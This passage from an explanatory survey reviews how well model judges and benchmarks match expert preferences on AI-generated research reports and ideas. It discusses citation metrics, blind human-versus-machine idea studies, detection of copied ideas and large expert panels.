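The benchmark ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format, which they suspect hurt Elicit's. Without Elicit, the system rankings match well, but with only ten pairs of systems, reversing one pair would change τ by 0.2. The correlation is weak for individual reports. The total score can help compare systems over many questions, but it poorly predicts which of two reports on the same question an expert would prefer.

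Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only one strong system and one weak one, the benchmark matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs. With the two strongest systems, it matched them on 43.4%. Easy comparisons raise agreement, as the weak submissions did at TREC. When other models replaced the judge, agreement over the six systems stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

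No single measure predicted the experts' preferences as well as the total did. In the main experiment, agreement with the experts was 47.3% for answer recall, 42.3% for citation precision, 41.9% for citation recall and 34.5% for answer relevance. These low figures don't show that the measures are wrong, because an expert may choose a report for its coverage even if its citations are worse, and a perfectly accurate citation score would not match that choice.

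Hwang and colleagues therefore had experts rate the four qualities directly. The experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims per report. In one round, four experts judged reports on questions in or near their own fields, which gave 60 pairs. In another, all five experts wrote questions about topics they knew very well, which gave 75 pairs.

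| Measure | Near own field: overall preference | Near own field: same quality | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The columns headed "same quality" show how often the model's score and the expert's rating of that quality favored the same report. Answer recall looks almost useless when judged against overall preferences, but it agrees reasonably well with ratings of coverage. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for validating a ranking of systems, but that validating a single measure requires ratings of the quality it is meant to measure. Citation precision is an exception, because its agreement with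 experts barely changed when they rated that quality directly. A percentage from 60 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

One problem was that the experts chose which claims to check, and the judge often checked others. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the model judge had also assessed. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% on whether an individual citation helped. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected, or about 21 claims, compared with four that only the researcher accepted. On this sample, the judge's citation recall would be about 21 points too high by the researchers' standard.

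### Why a well-cited idea can be a bad one

Even a flawless check that a citation supports a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true. Every citation in a report can be accurate while the report is wrong or out of date, which *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy." *CompareDR* (2026) therefore has its judge give separate verdicts on whether the original citation supports a claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does.

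For a research idea, the most damaging outdated claim is often that a problem is still open. Suppose our pipeline writes in 2026 that no method detects a certain kind of error, and cites a 2024 survey that makes the same claim. The citation is accurate, but if someone published such a method in 2025, the pipeline may propose it again.

Four invented proposals on our topic show how much citation quality and idea quality can differ. Each proposal makes ten claims, and we rate its novelty on the five-level scale from the first section.

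The first proposal is to ask a model the same question ten times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. An earlier paper did exactly this, so the idea is derivative, even though the proposal cites that paper accurately and has sound sources for its other claims.

The second makes the same proposal with the same ten claims, but eight of its ten citations point to papers that don't support those claims. A reader would have more trouble discovering that the idea is old, because the proposal no longer cites the paper that contains it.

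The third proposal is to generate similar questions whose answers a program can check, then use the model's error rate on those to estimate its chance of error on the original question. For this example, we assume that nobody has done this. The proposal cites good sources for ten claims about existing methods and their weaknesses.

The fourth idea is to use records of what people do after receiving a wrong answer, such as quietly redoing the task, to learn when to warn users. Two of its ten claims describe existing methods and have sound citations. The other eight are conjectures about how people behave, and if nobody has studied such records, there is nothing to cite for them.

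| Proposal | Citation precision | Citation recall | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative, perfect citations | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Derivative, bad citations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Original, perfect citations | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Original, few precedents | 100% | 20% | 4 |

Average citation recall is 60% for both the derivative pair and the original pair. A pipeline that selected proposals by citation recall would keep one copy of an old idea and one new idea, and discard the second and fourth proposals. Ranking by the number of effective citations would be worse for the fourth proposal, which has only two, compared with ten for the first.

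The fourth proposal's recall depends on how the judge treats uncited claims. If the judge accepts its eight conjectures as reasoning that needs no source, only the two factual claims count and recall rises to 100%. If the judge treats the conjectures as unsupported facts, recall stays at 20%. Conjectures are a normal part of a research proposal, so a rule designed for reports on existing knowledge needs checking before it is used to score ideas.

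Answer recall has a similar problem. It counts only points on a list of what a good answer should contain, so a new idea that isn't on the list adds nothing to the score.

These cases show that good citations and good ideas don't always go together, but not how often they differ. Pipelines that cite carefully might also have better ideas, since both could come from reading the literature well. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 ideas on machine-learning topics, either from the topic alone or with eight papers chosen by one of five search methods. Model judges scored the ideas, and the choice of method had only modest effects on average quality and novelty. Access to papers therefore doesn't guarantee a better idea, but this is only indirect evidence about careful citing, because the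 study didn't score citations.

A reference list may not show where an idea came from. In the same study, Wang and colleagues removed one supplied paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the words of an idea it had already written. They did this separately for the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the largest effect across all four parts. A proposal could therefore cite all eight accurately even if most had little influence on it. The measure is biased towards papers shown first, which tended to get higher influence scores even after shuffling.

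Good citations are still useful because they let a specialist check a proposal's premises, and in the first invented case they lead to the paper that makes the idea old. Bad citations can make a new idea look old. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received the same papers and claimed 38 times that one of the papers nearly matched a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of those claims (68%). A reader who trusted the systems' descriptions could have dropped a question that was still open.

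### When a judge counts a citation against an idea

Citing earlier work can also lower an idea's novelty score. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, saw this in a pilot of their method for improving ideas. The method makes small edits and has to name the insight or paper behind each one. They compared it with four alternatives, including a *review loop* that repeatedly criticizes and rewrites the whole idea without access to literature. All five methods started from the same three early ideas, and a model judge compared the final versions in pairs without knowing which method produced them.

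The judge preferred the review loop to Li and Chen's method on all three ideas. In its written reasons, the judge repeatedly held the method's own citations against it. In one case it objected that the main hypothesis was "already reported by The Distillation Game (2026), which B cites itself". The review loop made bolder claims that nobody had checked, and the judge rated it more novel.

The objection may have been correct. If a cited paper already contains the main hypothesis, the idea is less new, and a good judge should notice. But the comparison was unfair because the judge had evidence of earlier work related to only one of the ideas, so an idea could win by leaving such work out.

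We can't tell from the pilot how much this affected the result. It covered only three ideas, and the review loop generated about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, compared with about 5,000 for Li and Chen's method, so the loop had far more text to develop an idea in. Li and Chen's method also lost 3 to 0 to a loop that did search the literature, which suggests that citing papers wasn't its only disadvantage. Li and Chen draw no conclusion about their method from the pilot, and they had an interest in explaining its defeat.

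The paper's larger counts, 19 to 3 on novelty and 21 to 4 on excitement, come from a separate study and don't measure a penalty for citations. For each of 26 early ideas, Li and Chen paired the researchers' real next version with a rewrite that a model produced in one attempt, without tools or experiments. A model had reconstructed 21 of the early ideas from later papers. It also wrote up the researchers' versions from the papers' abstracts, leaving out the results. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the judge chose the same version both times.

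| Quality | Researchers' version preferred | Rewrite preferred | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The judge strongly favored the versions that researchers had pursued on novelty and excitement, though a second judge with access to a literature search was closer to even on novelty, at 13 to 9. Li and Chen are concerned about the first judge's overall verdict, which favored the untested rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs. Some of those ten preferences may have been reasonable, because an idea isn't better just because researchers carried it out.

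The study didn't vary the citations, so the only evidence for a citation penalty is still a handful of written reasons from the three-idea pilot. A direct test would be to show a judge the same idea with and without its references and count how often the novelty verdict changed.

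## Blind comparisons of machine ideas with human ideas

Some researchers ask experts to judge the idea itself, because good citations don't guarantee a good idea. In a blind comparison, experts score machine and human ideas without knowing which are which. The result depends on the machine, but also on who wrote the human ideas and how much effort they put in.

### A study with 104 researchers

Si and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They recruited researchers in natural language processing through chat groups, social media and a conference, and required each to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Of the 104 people who took part, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. The 24 who did both never reviewed their own idea. The writers, mostly doctoral students, had published 12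 papers on average. Each writer received $300, plus $1,000 if their idea was among the five that reviewers scored highest.

All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Such projects need little hardware, so other researchers could carry them out later. Each writer chose one of seven topics, and the agent produced an idea on the same topic. This gave 11 pairs on factuality, 10 on multilingual tasks, 9 on coding, 6 on uncertainty, 5 on safety, and 4 each on bias and math. Without this matching, differences in topic choice might have affected how the machine's ideas scored.

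The human and machine proposals followed the same template: title, problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten human and machine proposals apart were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The machine proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. The rewriting may not have removed that difference, and reviewers may have rewarded the extra detail.

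The reviewers saw three sets of 49 ideas. People wrote the first set, and the second contained the ideas the agent ranked highest among its own. For the third, the first author picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand, and 17 of these were also in the second set. Two to four people reviewed each idea, and a review took 32 minutes on average. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the scores below don't describe current models.

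### The scores

The 298 reviews gave these averages on a ten-point scale:

| Quality | Human ideas | Machine ideas, agent's ranking | Machine ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

To check whether chance could explain the differences, Si and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap:

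t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) and n is the number of reviews. For novelty, the agent's selection had 109 reviews with a standard deviation of 1.76, and the human ideas had 119 with a standard deviation of 1.79. The result is 0.80/0.235, or 3.4. If both kinds of idea were equally novel, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand studies. Si and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold because they were testing several qualities at once.

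This calculation treats reviews as independent, although several reviews may concern the same idea. A second test used each idea's average score, and the machine ideas still scored significantly higher for novelty (5.62 against 4.86, p = 0.03). A third test used only the 70 reviewers who had scored both human ideas and the agent's selection. They gave the machine ideas 0.94 points more for novelty on average, so the gap doesn't come from lenient reviewers receiving more machine ideas.

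Novelty was the only quality on which both machine sets outscored the human ideas in all three tests. The hand-picked set also scored higher on excitement in all three, and on overall quality in two. No test found a significant difference in feasibility, although the paper's abstract describes the machine ideas as slightly weaker on it.

The novelty gap is also modest for individual ideas. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of a machine idea would have a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human idea about five times out of eight.

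Reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of all ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions on language models, where reviewers could see experimental results. A difference between averages over a hundred reviews can still be meaningful despite random disagreement, but a single idea's score is a poor guide to that idea. The best model judge in the study matched the reviewers' top and bottom quarters only 53.3% of the time.

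Overall scores correlated with scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly with feasibility (0.10), so reviewers seem to have given feasibility little weight. They criticized machine ideas for vague details, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions, such as that a model can reliably flag its own hallucinations. Human ideas tended to make smaller changes to known methods, and one reviewer doubted that a human idea would be groundbreaking but thought it would "probably work".

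### What "better than expert ideas" can mean

The writers had ten days and spent between 2 and 15 hours, with an average of 5.5. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they came up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 had it before the study. On average, they ranked the idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. Si and colleagues conclude that the study probably collected these researchers' median ideas, not their best.

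A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The human ideas' novelty scores had a standard deviation of 1.26 points. If one researcher's ideas vary as much, an idea at the top-10% mark would score about 1.4 points above one at the top-43% mark. That is more than the 0.76-point gap between machine and human ideas. The real difference is probably smaller, because part of the spread comes from disagreement among reviewers and a researcher's best ideas may not be their most novel.

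On the other hand, the writers compared their submissions with ideas they had worked on. They had already chosen those ideas over others, so a median one may be better than most ideas a researcher has.

The agent also had many more attempts than the people did. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, for a total of roughly 1,400 distinct ideas over seven topics. The agent's ranker chose 49 of them, while each person submitted one idea. Having more ideas to choose from helps only if the ranker can identify good ones, and the agent's ranker barely beat chance on the ideas in this study. The hand-picked ideas scored higher on every quality, which suggests that a better ranker would have widened the gap. Producing many ideas with little effort is part of what such an agent offers, though the comparison could be considered unfair to the people.

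Reviewers rated a 2024 agent's selected ideas on prompting as more novel, on average, than ideas that researchers, most of them junior, had produced in a few hours on the same topics. This doesn't show that the agent could match the project a researcher would choose to spend the next year on, or that its ideas work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports that when researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, the machine ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores.

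### Other ways to collect human ideas

Researchers can choose a stronger or more natural set of human ideas, but each choice leaves some ideas out.

| Human comparison set | Ideas it leaves out | Do the authors know the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas written for a study | Those that need more time, or that people keep for themselves | No |
| Accepted papers rewritten as proposals | Those that failed, and those that reviewers rejected | Yes |
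| Accepted and rejected papers rewritten as proposals | Those that nobody finished | Yes |
| Hypotheses recorded before the experiments | Those that researchers won't share | No |

Si and colleagues planned to compare the agent's ideas with accepted papers, to answer the objection that the human writers in their study hadn't submitted their best ideas. In July 2024 they had the agent generate ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP 2024, a language-technology conference, and they stored the ideas before the conference announced its accepted papers. The agent therefore couldn't have copied from the announced list, though it could have seen any papers that were already online.

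Drawing the human ideas from accepted papers creates *survivorship bias*, because the set contains only the successes. Suppose people and a machine each produce ideas whose scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, and only human ideas that score 8 or more become papers. The average human idea in the set is then a 9 and the average machine idea a 5.5, although the two sources are equally good. Such a set favors people, while Si and colleagues' set probably favored the machine, so the same machine ideas could easily score above one set and below the other.

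Knowledge of the results can also leak into a rewritten proposal, even after someone removes every number. Suppose a group tests our three-language warning on all kinds of questions and finds that it works only for questions about dates. Its paper will probably open with the problem of wrong dates. A proposal based on that paper will make it seem that the group had identified the right problem before running the experiment, when the experiment revealed it.

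The leak can help the machine instead. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) uses models to extract the research problem from the first two pages of a paper, then asks a model for a solution. The extraction prompts say to leave out any part of the paper's own solution. Even if that works, the model proposing a solution starts from a problem that researchers have already found and framed, and finding and framing it may be much of the work.

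*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares human papers published after a cutoff date with proposals from agents that can use only papers from before it. The human papers may have an advantage, because their human authors may have read work that appeared after the cutoff. A language model summarizes both under the same five headings, which removes many differences of style: contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The study also compares each human paper with the other human papers. This gives a human baseline for each measure, which shows whether people score as low as an agent does.

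Including rejected papers adds some of the failures that published papers leave out. To choose a ranker for their agent, Si and colleagues rewrote 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions as proposals, paired accepted ones with rejected ones, and asked models which of each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, compared with only 53.3% on the ideas from the main study. The two tests differ in form, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The proposals may also carry traces of how the experiments went, because they were based on finished papers. The submissions were public before the model's release, so its training data may have included them. A rejected paper also isn't always a bad idea, since reviewers sometimes reject good ideas with poor experiments.

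Hypotheses that researchers record before their experiments avoid hindsight, and the researchers have usually thought about them for more than a few hours. They are hard to collect, because few researchers want to reveal a promising idea before they publish it. In Li and Chen's study, for example, a model reconstructed most of the early ideas from later papers. If the researchers who wrote the hypotheses also rate them, the comparison is no longer blind, because they will recognize their own.

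### Why scores of single ideas miss a lack of variety

In Si and colleagues' study, an AI agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 5% were not near-copies of earlier ones. To find the duplicates, a program turned each idea into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. Duplicates were common even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Distinct ideas became rarer as the agent generated more.

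A reviewer who scores one idea at a time can't see how similar the ideas are to each other. Suppose a machine writes ten proposals that each combine two known methods, while ten researchers propose ten different kinds of project. If every proposal deserves a 6, both sets average 6. But a research group that wants to explore a field gets much less from the machine's ten, because they would probably succeed or fail together.

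Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared whole collections of human and LLM ideas. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and had a model rewrite each paper's idea as a motivation and a method. For each paper, they also reconstructed a list of four to eight earlier works that could have led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and had each model propose its own idea.

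Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave every idea two labels, each from its own set of seven. The first is the reason for the study, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or a gap between separate literatures. The second is the type of method, such as a formal derivation, a new artifact or a synthesis of existing approaches.

To measure variety, Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy. For labels with shares p₁ to p₇, it is

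H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 7

This is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same one.

| Measure | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by connecting separate work ("bridge") | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Entropy of reasons | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

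They also calculated the total variation distance, the share of a model's ideas that would need a different label to match the human distribution:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The reasons given by DeepSeek-V4-Flash were at a distance of 0.400 from those in the human papers. Bridge ideas made up 52.2% of the model's output, 40 points more than in the human papers, and this difference accounts for virtually all of the distance.

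The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show most clearly why scoring ideas one at a time isn't enough. GPT-5.4-mini rated Sonnet's ideas less formulaic and slightly more specific than the human ones, but about 35% of them would have needed a different reason for their overall mix of reasons to match that of the human ideas.

In the cases Chen and colleagues tested, neither extended reasoning nor fuller source material brought the models' ideas closer to human ones. With extended reasoning turned on, the share of bridge ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models also moved further from the human distribution when they worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Using two models may add less variety than one would hope. Given the same earlier works, the two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other,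 compared with 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

Part of the gap may come from the study's design. A prompt that supplies several papers and asks for gaps across them invites ideas that connect those papers. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other wordings, but the human authors had never worked from such a list, which was drawn from their finished papers. Survivorship may also contribute, because researchers may think of just as many bridge ideas and drop them, or reviewers may reject them. Published papers would then look more varied than human thinking is. The labels seem fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.81 or more against two of the authors, although the 150 papers in that check had also helped shape the categories.

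The human collection also comes from thousands of research groups, while each machine collection comes from a single model. One researcher's ideas might be just as narrow, so the comparison is a little unfair to the model for someone choosing between a model and a colleague. It is more relevant to a whole field, because thousands of groups may come to rely on the same few models.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, found a similar narrowing with older models. In their reply to reviewers, they compared machine and human titles and abstracts on the same topics. The machine text was 0.81 times as spread out as the human text for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.72 times for GPT-4o, and a classifier could tell the two apart at least 97% of the time. This doesn't contradict Si and colleagues' 50%, because the text had not gone through their rewriting, but it shows that unedited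 text could reveal its source to a judge.

### Experts who searched for the source

Unlike Si and colleagues, Gupta and Pruthi told experts in the main part of their study to presume that a proposal copied existing work and to look for the source. The experts scored the proposal from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a one-to-one match with an existing method), with 4 for significant borrowing. If they found a likely source, Gupta and Pruthi asked its authors to check the claim.

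Thirteen experts examined 50 documents. Twelve of them each chose the three new proposals from Si and colleagues' agent that were closest to their expertise. The other 14 documents were examples from Si and colleagues' paper or the paper on The AI Scientist. In total, 40 documents came from Si and colleagues' agent, which had instructions not to copy the papers it retrieved.

The experts gave 18 of the 50 proposals (36%) a score of 4 or 5, and the sources' authors confirmed 12 of these (24% of the 50). A further 32% partly overlapped with earlier work, and two proposals were completely novel. None of the borrowed proposals credited its source. With only 50 proposals, the uncertainty range for the confirmed share is about 14% to 37%, and the experts didn't choose their proposals at random.

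Telling experts to presume copying may make them see it where there is none. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in code, where people find more bugs if they expect some, and can then check each one. Here the source papers' authors did the checking, but they may also be quick to recognize their own work in somebody else's.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the study had no human proposals for comparison. In response, Gupta and Pruthi had a model search old peer reviews of 990 human papers for complaints about copied ideas. The rate was about 3% overall and ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% by conference. This is weak evidence that people copy less than AI does, because those reviewers weren't looking for copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss copying unless they look for it, so the true rate among the human papers could be much higher.

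For the same reason, Gupta and Pruthi's study doesn't overturn Si and colleagues' result. It shows that a novelty score from a half-hour review can be too high, since their experts often spent more than an hour on one document. But Si and colleagues' reviewers may have scored the human ideas too high as well, although 80 of the 298 reviews did link to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new. To find out whether the novelty gap would survive, experts would have to search for earlier work in the same way for human and machine proposals, without knowing which were which.

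Automated detectors did poorly at identifying copied proposals. Gupta and Pruthi had an agent write 480 proposals that each deliberately copied one paper, then tested language models with and without a literature search, a scholarly question-answering system called OpenScholar, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin. None was accurate enough unless it was given the source paper. They mainly struggled to find the source, and the novelty filter in our example pipeline could fail for the same reason.

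The AI Scientist's developers replied that many of the uncited overlaps were the kind of omission human authors also make. That may be a fair answer to the charge of plagiarism, which depends on what an author is expected to know and credit. But it doesn't justify a high novelty score, because a method that has already been published isn't new, whatever the reason for the missing citation.

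## Large expert panels and how well model judges match them

Si and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about the same idea, and the best model judge in their study barely beat chance at matching them. In 2026, the researchers who ran two much larger panels concluded that model judges are poor substitutes for experts. But researchers in two smaller studies that year concluded that model judges agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other.

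### A panel of 105 researchers

Chen and colleagues built Ideation Arena to compare 24 systems: 14 language models working alone, and five agent designs that each ran on two different models. They recruited 105 computer-science researchers, from doctoral students to faculty, who made more than 6,000 blind comparisons.

Each comparison started from a published paper on a topic an expert knew. Every system received the titles and abstracts of that paper's references, but not the paper itself, and had to propose a new method without searching for anything else. The expert then compared two of the proposals with the system names hidden and chose the better one, called a tie or marked both as bad. Experts did this for overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity, also without looking anything up.

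Giving every system the same literature stops any of them from winning through a better search, but it puts agents designed to search at a disadvantage. On DeepSeek V3.2, only one of the five agent designs scored higher than the model alone. ResearchAgent came 17th without its paper search, so its rank is weak evidence of how the original system would perform. The arena's novelty verdicts are also weaker because its experts weren't allowed to look things up, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts found copied ideas by searching for the source.

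At least two experts judged 3,888 of the comparisons. They agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, and Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. Agreement on the other four qualities ranged from 53.8% to 56.5%, with alphas of 0.59 to 0.60.

The percentages and the alphas are hard to reconcile. If experts could choose only A or B and chose each equally often, chance disagreement would be 0.5 and alpha would be 1 − 0.432/0.5, or about 0.14. Ties can raise alpha, because a tie is closer to a win than a loss is. But even on the most generous assumptions, the arena's mix of wins and ties allows an alpha of only about 0.39. The reported alpha may measure something other than single verdicts, so the percentage is the safer guide to how often two experts agree.

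### Why the ranking is steadier than the verdicts

The ranking of the 24 systems hardly changes when some experts or research areas are left out. Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, and the new rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.980 with the original. When they left out one research area at a time, the correlation was 0.998.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose experts prefer system A's proposals to system B's 60% of the time. Any single verdict then has a 40% chance of favoring the weaker system. Over 500 comparisons, however, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A 60% win rate is therefore more than four standard errors above an even split, so the order of A and B is almost certain. Each system in the arena took part in 434 to 643 comparisons, against a mix of opponents.

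The systems also differed widely in quality. GPT-5.1 came first with a rating of 1293.8, and the weakest agent had 675.2. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.1 should win about 97% of comparisons with that agent but only 52.5% with the system in second place. A correlation of 0.980 among 24 systems still allows each to move by about 1.4 places, so the evidence supports broad tiers much better than the exact order at the top.

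Removing experts can show whether the ranking depends on particular people, but not whether most of them share a preference, such as one for longer proposals. Among systems with similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 55.8% of comparisons on overall quality. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at only 0.75 to 0.88, depending on which quality was rated. The adjusted rankings aren't necessarily fairer, since a longer proposal may contain detail that a researcher needs. Many of the weakest proposals read like abstracts and never explained their method.

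### How closely judges matched the panel

Chen and colleagues then gave the same pairs to 14 models. Ties counted for half a point.

| Quality | Chance | Weakest judge | Strongest judge | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 59.5% | 72.6% | 56.8% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 60.0% | 68.5% | 54.4% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 54.9% | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 56.3% | 65.7% | 56.5% |
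| Specificity | 51.1% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 55.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest judge of overall quality and GPT-4o the weakest. GPT-5.1, which wrote the best proposals, matched the experts only 64.3% of the time. Small differences between judges are unreliable. Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat Claude 4.5 Opus by 68.8% to 64.6% on the full set, but Opus won by 68.9% to 65.3% when Chen and colleagues reran both on 500 comparisons.

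They conclude that current judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences, since even the best is far from 100%. But no judge could reach 100%, because the experts contradict each other. Suppose that on every pair, an expert picks the more popular proposal with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree on 56.8% of pairs and all pairs are equally hard, about 68.4% of experts prefer the more popular proposal in each pair. A judge that always picked the more popular proposal would then match a single expert about 68.4% of the time, and no judge could do better. The limit is lower if some pairs are easier than others. In the extreme case, experts are unanimous on 13.6% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the limit is 56.8%.

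Yet the strongest judge scored 72.6%, so the two kinds of percentage can't be on the same scale. Ties may explain this. If the 56.8% counted only exact matches, including matching ties, the limit on the judges' more generous scale would be about 78%. But Chen and colleagues say they counted ties as half votes when measuring agreement, which is evidence against this explanation. The pairs that several experts judged may instead have been harder than the rest. The table therefore doesn't prove that judges outperform experts, but the limit is well below 100%, and the best judge may already be close to it.

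### Authors rate ideas drawn from their own papers

The other large panel had more raters and a very different task. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from 121,640 recent preprints, 68% of them in biology and 20% in medicine. A model extracted each paper's research question, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone.

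The researchers invited 112,101 authors to judge ideas that addressed the research question of their own paper. Of these, 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied usable ratings, covering 25,139 ideas. Each author rated up to five ideas from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's own willingness to adopt them. Those who responded resembled those who didn't in career length, publications, citations and past use of AI. But fewer than 5% of the invited authors supplied usable ratings, so the two groups may still have differed in their attitudes to AI.

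An extracted question can reveal its answer. "Does A increase B?" already contains the hypothesis that A increases B, so a model could simply repeat it. To set a threshold for detecting such leaks, Bao and colleagues had a model write 20 paraphrases of each of 1,000 human hypotheses. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the paraphrases. They then discarded any question and background containing a sentence whose similarity to the authors' hypotheses exceeded that threshold. This should remove most direct leaks, but it could miss a hypothesis that can be inferred only from several sentences together.

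Authors preferred ideas that resembled their own. Among ideas that an author gave the same scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, willingness to adopt rose by about 0.13 points for each 0.1 increase in similarity to the author's hypotheses. An extra point for novelty went with a similar rise (0.12), and an extra point for probability went with a larger one (0.31). A 0.1 increase in similarity also went with scores about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty.

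Some of this may be knowledge rather than bias. The authors had usually tested their own hypotheses by the time they rated the models' ideas, and researchers mostly publish hypotheses that worked, so an idea close to theirs may be more likely to be true. The ratings can't distinguish this from a preference for the familiar.

### Weak correlations and scores below chance

Three models then rated the same ideas on the authors' scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. None of their scores correlated with the authors' at more than 0.35 on any quality, so they accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the authors' scores. The models gave most ideas similar scores, just above the middle of the scale. Showing them the author's own hypotheses helped only slightly.

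No judge could have reached a correlation of 1, because some authors rate more leniently than others and a judge can't identify the lenient ones. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test with 5,000 pairs of ideas. In each pair, one author had rated both ideas and given them different scores. The ranges below cover novelty, feasibility and probability.

| Judge | Scoring each idea separately | Choosing the better idea directly |
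|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 41% to 55% | 59% to 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40% to 48% | 55% to 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% to 43% | 53% to 60% |

Gemini's 30% on novelty may not be worse than guessing, because the test counted it as an error when a judge gave both ideas the same score. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would get 30%, or 50% if each tie counted as half a point. When Gemini had to choose between the ideas, it got 53% on novelty. Bao and colleagues put little trust in these direct choices, because the judges' answers changed with the order of the ideas and the wording of the question.

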